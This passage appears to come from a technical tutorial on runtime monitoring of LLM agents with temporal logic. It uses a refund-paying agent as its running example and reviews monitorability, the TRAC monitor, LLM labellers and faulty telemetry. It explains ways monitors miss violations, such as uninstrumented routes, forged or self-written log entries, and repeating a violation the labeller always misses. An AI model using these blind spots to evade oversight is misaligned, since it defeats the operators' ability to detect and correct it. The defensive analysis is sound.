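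Progression needs no preparation and deals only with the trace that occurs, but it has to simplify and test a formula after every event. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) compared progression with automata on several data sets, including event logs from real business processes. Progression handled 18% more of the benchmarks, because building the automaton took too long for large formulas. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton alone. The automaton is probably the better choice for three short rules, but if dozens of rules are joined into a single formula, building it might never finish. TRAC, a system for monitoring LLM agents, uses progression.

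Progression has a larger advantage on rules about numbers. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, a number must rise at every step and must at some point equal 2. If it goes from 0 to 3, the rule is permanently broken, since a rising number cannot return to 2. An automaton that treats "the number rises" and "the number equals 2" as unrelated propositions does not detect this and leaves the verdict open. Adding the missing arithmetic can make the preparation run forever, and no algorithm gives the right verdict for every such rule. On the arithmetic benchmarks, progression was faster and handled more cases.

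### Why the halt rule never gets a verdict

The halt rule was undecided at every step of the refund agent's trace, and a longer log would not have decided it. Let u be any finite trace.

- Continue u with {h}, {h}, {h}, … Every violation in u now has a halt after it, and there are no new violations, so the trace satisfies the rule.
- Continue u with {p, v}, ∅, ∅, … The new violation has no halt at that step or any later one, so the trace breaks the rule.

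Some continuations of the finite trace u satisfy the halt rule and others violate it, so the verdict on u is "undecided". The same is true of every finite trace, so the rule is not monitorable. Compiling it produces a machine with a single state that outputs "undecided" for every log, even one in which the agent paid $900 without approval a year ago and has been running ever since.

Amjad and colleagues give essentially this proof for the rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, so the problem affects a very common kind of rule.

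A formula can also be monitorable and still have important violations that the monitor never reports. One example combines the halt rule with the invariant that a halted agent pays no refunds, G ¬(h ∧ p). After any finite beginning, a refund paid by a halted agent would break the combined formula, so it is monitorable. But if the agent commits a violation and never halts afterwards, the monitor reports "undecided" forever. Amjad and colleagues show that a formula gets a verdict on every trace only if every violation and every satisfaction can be detected from a finite part of the trace. "The agent pays no refund in its first ten steps" is such a formula.

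*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) proposes monitoring such formulas as far as possible and stopping when no verdict can be reached. Suppose a rule requires an agent in test mode to pay a dummy refund eventually, and an agent in live mode to undergo inspections infinitely often. The mode is fixed at the first step. In test mode, the rule is satisfied once the agent pays the dummy refund. In live mode, no finite log can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated, so the monitor stops at once to save resources. For the halt rule, it would stop before the first event, and the operator would at least know to write a different rule.

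### Adding a deadline

The bounded halt rule, B = G(v → F≤3 h), allows three steps for the halt. It is a safety property, so a monitor can detect every violation. F≤3 h means h ∨ X F≤2 h, so each step without a halt lowers the bound by one. Once the remaining formula is F≤0 h, the halt must occur at the next step the monitor reads.

The refund agent's actual trace keeps this deadline. To see the rule fail, suppose that the channel loses the halt request and the agent runs on without doing anything at steps 4 and 5:

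| After step | Remaining formula, actual trace | Remaining formula, request lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | F≤2 h ∧ B | F≤2 h ∧ B |
| 3 | F≤1 h ∧ B | F≤1 h ∧ B |
| 4 | B | F≤0 h ∧ B |
| 5 | B | false |

If the request is lost, the verdict changes to "violated" at step 5, three steps after the refund. If k were 1, the monitor would report a violation at step 3 of the actual trace.

The remaining formulas in the table are also the compiled monitor's five states: no open violation, three stages of the countdown, and "violated". A second violation during the countdown adds no state, because a halt by the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

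The monitor never reports "satisfied", since the agent could always commit another violation and miss the deadline. After one missed deadline, it reports "violated" permanently, even if the halt comes only one step late, so an operator must restart it to learn of later violations. Someone also has to choose k. A deadline counted in steps never expires if steps stop arriving. A report at step 5 does not undo the missed deadline. Which rules a monitor can enforce in advance is a separate question.

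### Provisional verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart consider it impractical to give up rules without deadlines, because people need them so often. Their paper *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007) splits "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". When the three-valued verdict is undecided, the monitor evaluates the formula as if the run had just ended. Under this reading, F h is false if no halt has occurred, while G φ is true if φ has held at every step so far.

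For the halt rule, the verdict is "possibly true" after steps 0 and 1, "possibly false" after steps 2 and 3, and "possibly true" again from step 4. It is "possibly false" exactly when a violation has not yet been followed by a halt, which an operator would want to see on a screen.

A provisional verdict can change any number of times and guarantees nothing about the future. It can also depend on little more than when the system is observed. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off forever, with a formula requiring it to be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the formula, but the verdict changes each time the light switches on or off. In the refund example, the verdict is "possibly false" both one second and one month after the $900 payment. An operator who wants to distinguish these cases needs a clock, and raising an alarm after a certain time amounts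 to setting a deadline.

### Logs of runs that have ended

An auditor who checks the log of a finished run doesn't need the word "possibly", because LTL over finite traces, usually written LTLf, makes every formula either true or false on a complete log. The refund agent's six-step log satisfies the halt rule, but it would have broken the rule if the run had ended after step 3.

Winkler and colleagues also use this logic for live monitoring, with four verdicts. A formula is currently satisfied or currently violated if that would be the result were the run to end now, but a continuation could change it. It is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no continuation could change the result. They note that every LTLf formula is monitorable, which is not true of ordinary LTL. For the halt rule, however, the verdict only alternates between currently satisfied and currently violated, as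 with the provisional verdicts above.

The log has to end when the run ends. If a team cuts its log at midnight, and a violation at 23:59 is followed by a halt at 00:01, the first file counts as breaking the rule because it doesn't include the halt, and the second file contains a halt with no apparent cause.

Some formulas also change meaning on finite traces. G F h and F G h, which differ on infinite traces, both mean only that the agent is halted at the last step. "Next" needs two versions because the last step has no successor. The strong version is false there, and the weak version is true. If the agent commits a violation at the last step and the rule uses the strong version to define F≤3 h, the log breaks the rule even though the deadline has not passed. With the weak version, the log satisfies the rule. An auditor should decide which result is right before reading the log.

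### Degrees of violation

Another remedy changes what the monitor measures. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, re-examined 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used as a benchmark. Of these, 43, or 44%, are not monitorable under the three-valued semantics. Robust LTL (rLTL) replaces the single question whether a condition always holds with four questions of decreasing strictness, and the monitor answers each one separately. For "the agent never commits a violation", the answers on the refund agent's trace are:

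| Question | Formula | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is every step free of violations? | G ¬v | undecided | no |
| Are all steps from some point on? | F G ¬v | undecided | undecided |
| Are infinitely many steps? | G F ¬v | undecided | undecided |
| Is at least one step? | F ¬v | yes | yes |

An ordinary monitor for G ¬v gives no new information after step 2. The robust monitor distinguishes an agent that has misbehaved once from one that has misbehaved at every step. Mascle and colleagues have in mind cases such as a drone that is unstable during a windy take-off but then flies steadily.

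All 97 formulas are monitorable in rLTL, and for 76 of them the robust monitor has more distinct outputs than the ordinary one. For the 54 formulas that are monitorable in both LTL and rLTL, the robust monitors are on average only about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary ones. None of the 97 robust monitors has more than eight states.

The 100% figure means less than it appears to, because a formula counts as monitorable if at least one of the four questions can always still be answered. For the halt rule, the weakest question is whether v → F h holds at some step. The answer is yes as soon as there is a step without a violation, so the refund agent's monitor has its answer after step 0. The other three questions stay undecided forever, so the robust monitor cannot detect a missing halt either. In rLTL, the negation of a monitorable formula also may not be monitorable. For example, "the agent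 is halted infinitely often" is monitorable, but its negation is not.

### Monitoring under an assumption

The proof that the halt rule never gets a verdict assumed that u could continue in any way, including ways the real system could never produce. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, give the monitor a model of the system and consider only the infinite traces that fit both the model and the log. The verdict is "conditionally true" if all of these traces satisfy the formula, "conditionally false" if none does, and "inconclusive" if only some do. If no trace fits both the model and the log, the verdict is "out of model".

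Suppose the monitor assumes that a halt is permanent, G(h → G h). Given the halt at step 4, h then holds at every later step. Every violation, past or future, therefore has a halt at the same step or later, so the monitor can report at step 4 that the halt rule is satisfied. Before that step, the verdict is inconclusive.

If somebody restarts the agent at step 6, the log contains a step with h followed by one without it. No trace fits both this log and the assumption, so the verdict permanently becomes "out of model". The earlier "satisfied" no longer holds, because it depended on an assumption that the log now contradicts. The monitor cannot distinguish a real restart from a missing log event. A shop that permits restarts could assume only that a halted agent stays halted until staff give permission. This would avoid the contradiction, but the halt rule would again be inconclusive after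 step 4, since a restarted agent might commit another violation.

A monitor can also use assumptions about the system to detect that a rule without a deadline has been broken. Cimatti and colleagues give the example of a heated water tank, where the rule is that whenever somebody switches the heating on, the temperature eventually reaches 100 degrees. This is a response property, like the halt rule. In their model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heating is on and falls while it is off, and only a permanent fault can turn the heating off. The monitor can't observe faults directly. If somebody switches the heating on at 0 degrees, and the temperature rises to 20 and then falls to 10, the monitor reports a violation at this third observation. The fall shows that a fault has turned the heating off, and because the fault is permanent, the tank will never reach 100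 degrees.

With a deadline of seven steps, the same model lets the monitor warn early. If the tank is still below 40 degrees after four steps, it can gain at most 60 degrees in the remaining three, so the monitor reports the violation three steps before the deadline.

These verdicts require more computation than ordinary monitoring. The simplest algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues calls a model checker twice after every observation, and the problem it checks grows with the log. A better one stores only the set of states the system could be in, and with further shortcuts it calls the full model checker at most twice in a run.

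Fairness assumptions can make the verdict useless. Suppose the monitor for G(d → F h) uses the four-state model of the controller, with weak fairness on delivery. That model satisfies the formula, so the monitor reports "conditionally true" before reading any events. If the channel then breaks and never delivers a halt request, the verdict doesn't change, because no finite log can violate weak fairness. If we replace weak fairness with the assumption that delivery takes at most two steps, the second Waiting step after an alert violates that assumption, and the monitor reports "out of model".

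## Turning logs into true-or-false propositions

The proof about the refund agent's controller established G(d → F h), meaning that every alert leads to a halt. The shop wants the halt rule, G(v → F h), which requires every actual violation to lead to a halt. This rule follows from the proven formula if G(v → F d) also holds, meaning that every violation leads to an alert. The proof does not cover G(v → F d) because the controller's model has no variable for v.

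Every violation leads to an alert, and every alert leads to a halt. Because response properties are transitive, these two premises together imply the halt rule, which says that every violation leads to a halt. If the alert comes within m steps of the violation and the halt within n steps of the alert, the halt comes within m + n steps of the violation. In the running example, both delays are one step, so the agent halts two steps after the $900 refund.

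Without the premise about detection, the controller's rule G(d → F h) implies nothing about real violations. The trace {p, v}, {p, v}, {p, v}, … satisfies the rule because d is never true. The controller could therefore satisfy its rule while the agent keeps paying unapproved refunds, for example if the shop switched its detector off.

Like the halt rule, G(v → F d) allows one late event to count for several violations, so an alert on Friday also counts for a refund that the detector missed on Monday. Adding a deadline, as in G(v → F≤m d), prevents most of these cases. Catching false alarms requires a separate rule, such as G(d → O≤m v), which requires a violation within the last m steps before each alert.

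An engineer can prove part of the detection claim. If the detector is a short program that compares amounts with approvals, the engineer can add it to the model and prove that it raises an alert whenever the records show an unapproved refund above $500. The engineer still has to check empirically whether the records show every such refund.

### Labelling functions

A labelling function turns raw inputs, outputs and logs into atomic propositions. Engineers have long used LTL in robotics, where *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) defines the labelling function as L: X → 2^AP, which maps each state of the robot to the set of propositions true in that state. A floor plan and the robot's position are enough to determine whether a proposition such as "the robot is in the lab" is true.

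For language models, Alamdari and colleagues use a function L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, where I is the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs and P the set of propositions. The function takes the whole history of inputs and outputs because a single message may not be enough to determine whether a proposition is true. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is an approval only if an earlier message asked for one. The definition is deliberately broad and allows classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and LLMs.

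Fixed rules on tool names and arguments are the easiest labelling functions to check, because the same record always gets the same label and anyone can read the rule. They can also use running totals. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a proposition may compare a limit with a count of calls, a token total or an argument stored from an earlier call. The program decides each proposition at the current step, so the formula stays propositional. A shop could total the refunds on each order this way and catch an agent that pays $900 as two refunds of $450.

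Rules of this kind work well for requirements about the order of actions. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use them to score how closely an agent's tool calls follow a procedure, without an LLM judge. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) checked tool order and hand-offs in a system of three agents. With large models, the system satisfied every rule across many runs. When the researchers used smaller models for two of the agents, the rules flagged tools called in the wrong order and failed hand-offs.

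For free text, the rule writer in *MENTOR* declares what to extract. A customer's request becomes a pseudo tool call with named fields, and a tool's free-text result gets a label from a fixed list. The temporal rules can then treat text and tool calls alike, but the extraction still has to be correct.

A trained classifier can do this by scoring each message, with the proposition counted as true above a threshold the engineer chooses. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. LLMs that give scores have the same trade-off. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had 16 LLMs rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent sessions from 1 to 10. Some models judged systematically more severely than others, so a threshold of 7 can produce different propositions depending on which LLM reads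 the log. Strong general models are also not always good judges. Apollo Research lists Opus 4.6 among the models that seem rarely useful as single judges because other models dominate them.

An LLM can also answer yes or no for each proposition. *AutoRAS* (2026) tested four LLMs this way on 100 recorded runs, which humans had checked for nine types of failure. The LLMs matched 94.9% to 96.6% of the 900 human judgements. *AlphaDiana* (2026) used 17 error codes and found 88.0% agreement between an LLM and human annotators. On a subset of 347 decisions, the LLM agreed with the humans 86.7% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 85.0% of the time. When two people disagree this often, part of the problem is that the proposition itself is vague.

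A labeller can sometimes check other evidence rather than interpret text. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates LLM judges that query the environment and its tools instead of relying on the transcript. If the refund agent writes "I have checked with my manager", such a judge could look for the manager's approval in the staff system.

### The TRAC monitor and its theorem

TRAC, the system of Alamdari and colleagues, separates labelling from temporal reasoning. At each step, the labelling function produces the set of true propositions, and the monitor updates the remaining formula by progression, the rewriting method from the previous section. It then reports "satisfied", "violated" or neither. Whenever the formula changes, TRAC also saves the step number, input, output, propositions and remaining formula, so an auditor can trace a verdict back to the labels that produced it.

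The central theorem assumes that the labelling function never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one. Under that assumption, every "satisfied" or "violated" verdict that TRAC reports is correct and final, although progression can still miss some verdicts.

The proof follows directly from earlier results about progression, so only the assumption is specific to language models. The theorem does not cover a labeller that is right 99% of the time. For G ¬v, wrongly labelling v as true once makes the verdict "violated" permanently, and missing one violation can leave the verdict undecided forever.

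Partly for this reason, a variant called TRAC_R restores the original formula after every final verdict and continues monitoring. This lets an operator count violations, but it also discards unfinished obligations. For example, if the bounded halt rule has k = 3 and violations occur at steps 2 and 4 with no halt, TRAC_R reports the missed deadline at step 5 and resets. The reset discards the obligation to halt by step 7, so the monitor never reports the second missed deadline.

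### Comparing TRAC with language-model judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC_R on logs from LLM agents in three simulated environments. The agents were given the rules for each environment but sometimes broke them. In IPC-Trucks, an agent plans deliveries of 20 packages with one truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. In TextWorld, an agent cooks a meal under four rules, one of which forbids taking the knife unless the agent cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, an agent takes measurements under five rules, such as measuring a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

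The researchers compared four ways of finding the violations:

- An LLM judge reads the log and the rules in English.
- The judge also sees one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- The judge sees the examples and the true propositions at every step.
- An LLM labels the propositions and TRAC_R evaluates the formulas.

They scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which combines precision, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the method reports:

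F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

According to the paper, TRAC_R with an LLM labeller had the highest F1 throughout. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list their values. Even with small labelling models, TRAC_R beat the largest LLM judges. Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably help them, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in reasoning about order and timing.

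The comparison somewhat favours TRAC. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running TRAC_R itself on labels that a program read from the simulator. This is sensible because progression makes no logical errors, but it means TRAC_R can lose points only through wrong labels. A judge can also lose points by reading an English rule differently from the person who wrote the formula.

The appendix gives the accuracy of each labelling model:

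| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In IPC-Trucks, the LLMs get more than one label in five wrong, although Alamdari and colleagues call them very effective labellers. The smallest and largest models do about equally well there, so a better model would probably not fix the problem. The errors may come from the prompt, which has the LLM judge whether an action satisfies a proposition, but whether an area of the truck is free depends on what the agent loaded earlier.

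Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. If one step in 10,000 contains a violation, a labeller that never reports one is 99.99% accurate. An operator needs to know both the share of real violations the labeller catches and the share of harmless steps it flags.

### Long gaps and many rules

Alamdari and colleagues wrote synthetic logs to study temporal reasoning without labelling errors. Each step names an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so the labels are obvious. Because the events are random, an LLM cannot guess what probably comes next, as it could if a log showed an invoice followed by a payment. The judges had to say whether each log satisfied a formula. Half the logs did, so guessing would score 50%.

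The simple formula, F(A ∧ X F B), requires event A and, at some later step, event B. The gap between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell nearly to chance as it grew, while frontier models stayed accurate. On a complex formula with sixteen alternative sequences of events, smaller models fell to chance, and frontier models also became less accurate as the gap grew.

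Accuracy also dropped when the researchers raised the number of rules from 1 to 20 or described more objects at each step. Writing the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula to the prompt did not reliably help. The researchers did not run TRAC on these logs because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

All the models in these experiments are more than a year old, so newer ones may handle longer gaps. The judges also had no tools. The task would be much easier for an LLM that could write a short program to search the log for A and then B, but the code would then be doing the temporal reasoning, much as it does in TRAC.

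### Predicting violations

A further version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and uses the share that break a rule as an estimate of the risk. The samples contain only the agent's outputs, without replies from the environment. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
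- It adds the endangered rule to the agent's prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the same LLM that has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task.

Over 40 runs in each environment, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these methods than with none. The agents' task performance did not fall significantly. The paper again plots the violation rates without listing them. The size of the improvement varied, so an operator would have to test which method suits a particular agent.

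### How labelling errors add up

Suppose the rule forbids a sequence of three events: the agent asks for approval, staff refuse, and the agent pays anyway. If the labeller catches each event with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, the monitor recognises the sequence with probability

0.9³ = 0.729,

or 73% of the time. To recognise it 99% of the time, the labeller would have to catch each event with probability 0.997.

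The effect of a missed label depends on where it appears in the formula. In the approval rule, G(b → O a), missing a large refund (b) can hide a violation, while missing an approval (a) makes a permitted refund look like a violation. Missing fewer approvals therefore reduces false alarms but doesn't catch more violations.

False alarms accumulate with time. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and every flag halts the agent, the probability of at least one needless halt within 1,000 steps is

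1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Reducing this to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about one in 20,000 steps. When violations are rare, a smaller share of alerts is genuine. With one violation per 100,000 steps, the original labeller would raise about 100 false alarms for every real violation, so fewer than 1% of alerts would be genuine. Staff might start restarting the agent without reading the alerts.

Errors are often correlated, because a labeller repeats the same mistaken interpretation. The systematic differences in severity that Apollo Research found are one reason to expect this. Correlation can help. If the labeller catches each of the three events with probability 0.9, the chance of catching all three ranges from 70%, if it never misses more than one, to 90%, if it always misses the three together. Likewise, if false alarms come in bursts of ten, the chance of a needless halt within 1,000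 steps falls from 63% to about 10%.

Correlated labelling errors do the most damage when an agent repeats a violation. Suppose the labeller catches 90% of unapproved refunds. If its errors are independent, an agent that pays five such refunds escapes detection every time with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But suppose the labeller catches 90% because it recognises nine of ten equally common kinds of unapproved refund and always misses the tenth. An agent that pays the same kind all five times then has a 10% chance of escaping every time, because it never triggers an alert if it repeats the kind the labeller misses.

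Neither calculation applies when somebody provokes the errors. A customer can try different wordings until the labeller wrongly labels his message as a staff approval, then reuse the wording that worked. The agent's wording can cause the same error, whether or not anyone intended it. The catch rate may be zero on those inputs, even if it is 99% on ordinary messages. A competitor could also halt the agent whenever he likes by sending harmless messages that look like violations.

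### Allowing the label to be unknown

Some monitors accept "unknown" as a label. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) deals with inputs that are imprecise or missing. If a blurred receipt shows a refund of between $450 and $480, v is false whatever the exact amount. If the range is $450 to $550 and there is no approval, v could be true or false, so G ¬v stays undecided. Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If the shop pays refunds only in multiples of $100, for example, the amount must be $500.

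*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) also designs monitors that avoid wrong verdicts when they cannot observe every proposition. With limited resources, these monitors can select which propositions to observe and change the selection during the run. For the refund agent, such a monitor could run a resource-intensive check of the conversation only after a large refund. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson and Logan, 2026) gives a logic for reasoning about what such monitors can determine.

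These methods help only if the labeller detects its own uncertainty. If an LLM confidently labels a forged approval as genuine, the monitor receives a definite value rather than "unknown".

### Does formal monitoring only move the uncertainty?

A sceptic could object that TRAC's theorem assumes away the hard part, which is understanding what the agent did, and that applying exact logic to unreliable labels gives a false impression of certainty.

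The uncertainty does remain, but the accuracy of labels is easier to measure than the accuracy of verdicts on whole logs. A person can usually decide in a few seconds whether one message promises a refund. Deciding whether a log of 1,000 steps obeys 27 rules takes much longer, and the person may make the same temporal errors as an LLM judge. Measuring the labels separately also makes it easier to find what needs fixing. The 78% accuracy in IPC-Trucks points to a problem with the labeller, whereas a judge's low F1 could come from misreading an event or from losing track of the order of events.

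Readers also need to know which part of a system a published figure measures. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* reports more than 99% soundness, measured as a frequency on benchmarks, for ARc, an Amazon product that checks an AI system's text with automated reasoning. TRAC's soundness is a theorem, but it depends on an error rate that somebody still has to measure.

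Human labelling is expensive, so it makes sense to combine a small set of human labels with many machine labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents a software library for this. In its simplest form, the method takes the machine-labelled rate for all the data and adds the human rate minus the machine rate on the sample that humans labelled. Suppose an LLM finds refund promises in 2% of 100,000 messages. Staff check a random 1,000 of those messages and find 26 promises where the LLM found 20. The corrected estimate is 2% + 0.6% = 2.6%. The method also gives a confidence interval.

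Measuring how many violations the labeller catches is harder because it requires real violations. Estimating a catch rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 384 violations. If one refund in 10,000 is a violation, staff would have to examine about 3.8 million refunds to find that many. Testers can plant violations instead, as Apollo Research did by inserting failures into recorded coding sessions, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones.

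The refund shop can avoid most of this work by defining v carefully. Its systems record both amounts and approvals, so a fixed rule can decide v without interpreting the conversation. Only rules about what the agent tells customers, such as a ban on promising refunds it cannot pay, need a labeller that reads text.

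## Missing, late and forged events

A fixed rule that compares amounts with approvals can label every refund correctly only if the log contains every refund and every approval. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, point out that most runtime verification methods assume the monitor has complete and error-free access to the trace. The survey lists several reasons why it may not: faulty instrumentation, imprecise measurements, badly configured access rules, and sampling, which means recording only some events to reduce the monitor's overhead.

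### Five assumptions behind a verdict

A monitor's verdict on the refund agent depends on five assumptions about its telemetry, the events and measurements that the system records and sends. In each row of the table, one of these assumptions is false. As before, a means that staff give an approval, and b means that the agent pays a refund above $500. A false alarm is a reported violation that never happened. A silent pass is a real violation that the monitor doesn't report.

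| Assumption | What happened | What the monitor reads | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant action produces an event | ∅, {p}, {p, v}, ∅ | ∅, {p}, ∅, ∅ | G ¬v | Silent pass |
| Events arrive, in order, with usable timestamps | ∅, {a}, {b}, ∅ | ∅, {b}, {a}, ∅ | G(b → O a) | False alarm |
| Silence means that nothing happened | {p, v}, ∅, {h}, {h} | {p, v}, ∅, ∅, ∅ | G(v → F≤3 h) | False alarm |
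| The agent cannot write to the log | ∅, ∅, {b}, ∅ | ∅, {a}, {b}, ∅ | G(b → O a) | Silent pass |
| The log has every field the formula mentions | ∅, {a}, {b}, ∅ | ∅, ∅, {b}, ∅ | G(b → O a) | False alarm |

In the first row, the agent pays $900 by a route that nobody instrumented, such as issuing store credit instead of calling the payment tool. The log looks the same as it would if the agent had not made the payment, so no analysis of the log alone can reveal it.

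The second row could occur if approvals and payments come from different servers and the approval takes longer to arrive. If staff approve a refund only after the agent has paid it, but the payment event is delayed, the monitor reads the approval first and reports no violation. Wrong clocks have similar effects on deadlines. Suppose the agent must halt within 30 seconds of a violation. It commits one at 12:00:00 and halts at 12:00:35. If the controller's clock is 15 seconds slow, the log puts the halt at 12:00:20, and the monitor misses the broken deadline.

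In the third row, the connection fails after the first step, and the monitor adds an empty step for every minute without an event. The agent halts in time, but the report of the halt never arrives, so the monitor raises a false alarm. Adding empty steps can also hide violations, because an unapproved refund during the outage becomes an empty step too. A monitor that adds no steps avoids the false alarm, but its countdown stops during the outage, so it doesn't detect a missed deadline.

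The case in the fourth row can arise without a scheming agent, for example when an LLM that summarises its own conversations into the log mentions an approval that nobody gave.

In the last row, the shop's system records payments but not approvals, so a is false at every step and the monitor flags every large refund. If the system recorded approvals but left out amounts, b would be false at every step and the monitor would flag nothing. Unlike a lost message, a missing field affects every run, so a test with one approved and one unapproved refund would expose either problem.

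### Which verdicts survive which faults

Some rules are much less sensitive to bad telemetry than others. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer model four faults in the channel between a system and its monitor. Loss removes a step from the trace, reordering swaps two neighbouring steps, repetition duplicates a step, and corruption replaces a step with another. Their real examples include out-of-order messages from the Mars Science Laboratory and spurious readings caused by dropped drone telemetry.

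A verdict is trustworthy under a fault if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the trace it received, it would also have reached it on the trace the system sent. A formula is immune to a fault if "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" are all trustworthy under it. Applying these definitions to three rules for the refund agent gives the following errors:

| Fault | G ¬v | G(b → O a) | G(v → F≤3 h) |
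|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Silent pass | Both | Both |
| Reordering | None | Both | Both |
| Repetition | None | None | False alarm |
| Corruption | Both | Both | Both |

The truth of G ¬v depends only on whether v occurs anywhere, so the order and number of steps don't matter. Losing events can hide a violation but can't create one, so a reported violation is real even if the channel loses half the events. The approval rule is more fragile because it depends on an earlier event. If the channel loses the approval, an approved refund looks like a violation. The deadline is sensitive even to empty steps, in which nothing happens. Repeating one can use up the three steps allowed, and losing one can make a late halt look on time.

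The result for G ¬v generalizes. A property is permissive if a trace that violates it still does so after steps are inserted. The sent trace is the received trace with the lost steps put back, so a "violated" verdict on a permissive property can be trusted despite loss. A property is tolerant if a trace that satisfies it still does so after steps are inserted. For a tolerant property such as F p, a "satisfied" verdict can be trusted despite loss.

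Immunity alone is not a reason to choose a rule. The halt rule without a deadline is immune to all four faults only because its verdict is always "undecided".

No useful rule in the table still works when steps can be corrupted, but counting can help if the number of corrupted steps has a known limit. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most l steps are corrupt and the log shows at least k + l occurrences of an event, at least k of them really happened. They also prove that no lower threshold is safe, so a monitor using this one acts as early as it can without risking a false alarm. For example, if a shop wants to act once the agent has committed three violations, and at most two log entries may be wrong, the monitor has to wait for five recorded violations, because two of the first four could be false.

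Waiting can let an agent reach the limit undetected, because corruption can also erase violations. Only a log with no recorded violations guarantees that there were fewer than three. If the log shows between one and four, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent has reached the limit.

Ferguson and colleagues show that enough loss, corruption and repetition can turn any non-empty finite trace into any other. Unless these faults are restricted in some way, the received trace is compatible with anything the system might have done, so the log provides no evidence of its behavior.

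A second channel can compensate for faults in the first. Suppose the first channel may swap one pair of neighbouring steps and the second may corrupt one step. If both report "approval, payment, halt", and each step can contain only one of these events, the first two entries are correct. If the first channel had swapped two of these three entries, the second channel's matching report would contain two errors, but it can contain only one. The third entry remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with a fourth and the second may have corrupted it.

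### Monitors for incomplete logs

Taleb and colleagues classify twelve methods for monitoring with imperfect data. Some fill each gap with every event that could have occurred there, some put a symbol in the gap, and others estimate the missing events from a probabilistic model. Their outputs range from a cautious set of possible verdicts to a probability that the formula holds. Five methods handle only missing events, and one handles only events in the wrong order. None handles missing events, imprecise events, wrong order and imprecise timestamps together, and the survey has no category for forged events.

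A monitor can conclude more after events are lost if the channel reports the loss. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) distinguishes a channel that reports how many events it dropped from one that drops them silently. Suppose the monitor for G(v → F≤3 h) reads {p, v}, "2 missing", ∅. The halt may be among the missing steps, so the monitor should keep the verdict open instead of reporting a missed deadline. If the drops were silent, the monitor would have to allow for a gap between any two events. When the channel reports zero drops, the absence of v shows that the agent sent no report of a violation.

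A monitor can often handle delayed events if the maximum delay is known. *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* (2024) describes a monitor that considers every trace that could have produced the observed one through delays of up to B steps, and reports the most specific verdict that covers them all. In the refund example, suppose B is 2 and the monitor reads a large refund at step 5 with no earlier approval. If no approval has arrived by step 7, the violation is certain. If one arrives at step 6, staff may have given it before or after the payment, and knowing the maximum delay isn't enough to determine which. Industrial networks often guarantee a maximum delay, but on the open internet an engineer would have to assume one.

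The same work notes that networks often lose packets in bursts. A monitor can use a limit on burst length if the system reports its state repeatedly. For example, a halted agent could report h at every step. If the network never loses more than two reports in a row, three consecutive steps without h prove that the agent was not halted during at least one of them. If the system reports an approval only once, the monitor can miss it even with this limit. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) studies this difference for rules that a program extracts from data, and examines how a rule's sensitivity to loss depends on which of its events are irreplaceable and which are interchangeable.

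Even when nothing limits the gaps, a monitor can estimate what happened during them. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) considers programs with real-time constraints, where a control mechanism sometimes switches the monitor off to reduce overhead. A statistical model learns the program's normal behavior and fills in the gaps. This is reasonable if violations are as likely during gaps as at other times, but it would give a poor estimate for an agent that misbehaves mainly when the monitor is off.

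### Five approval rules on recorded agent runs

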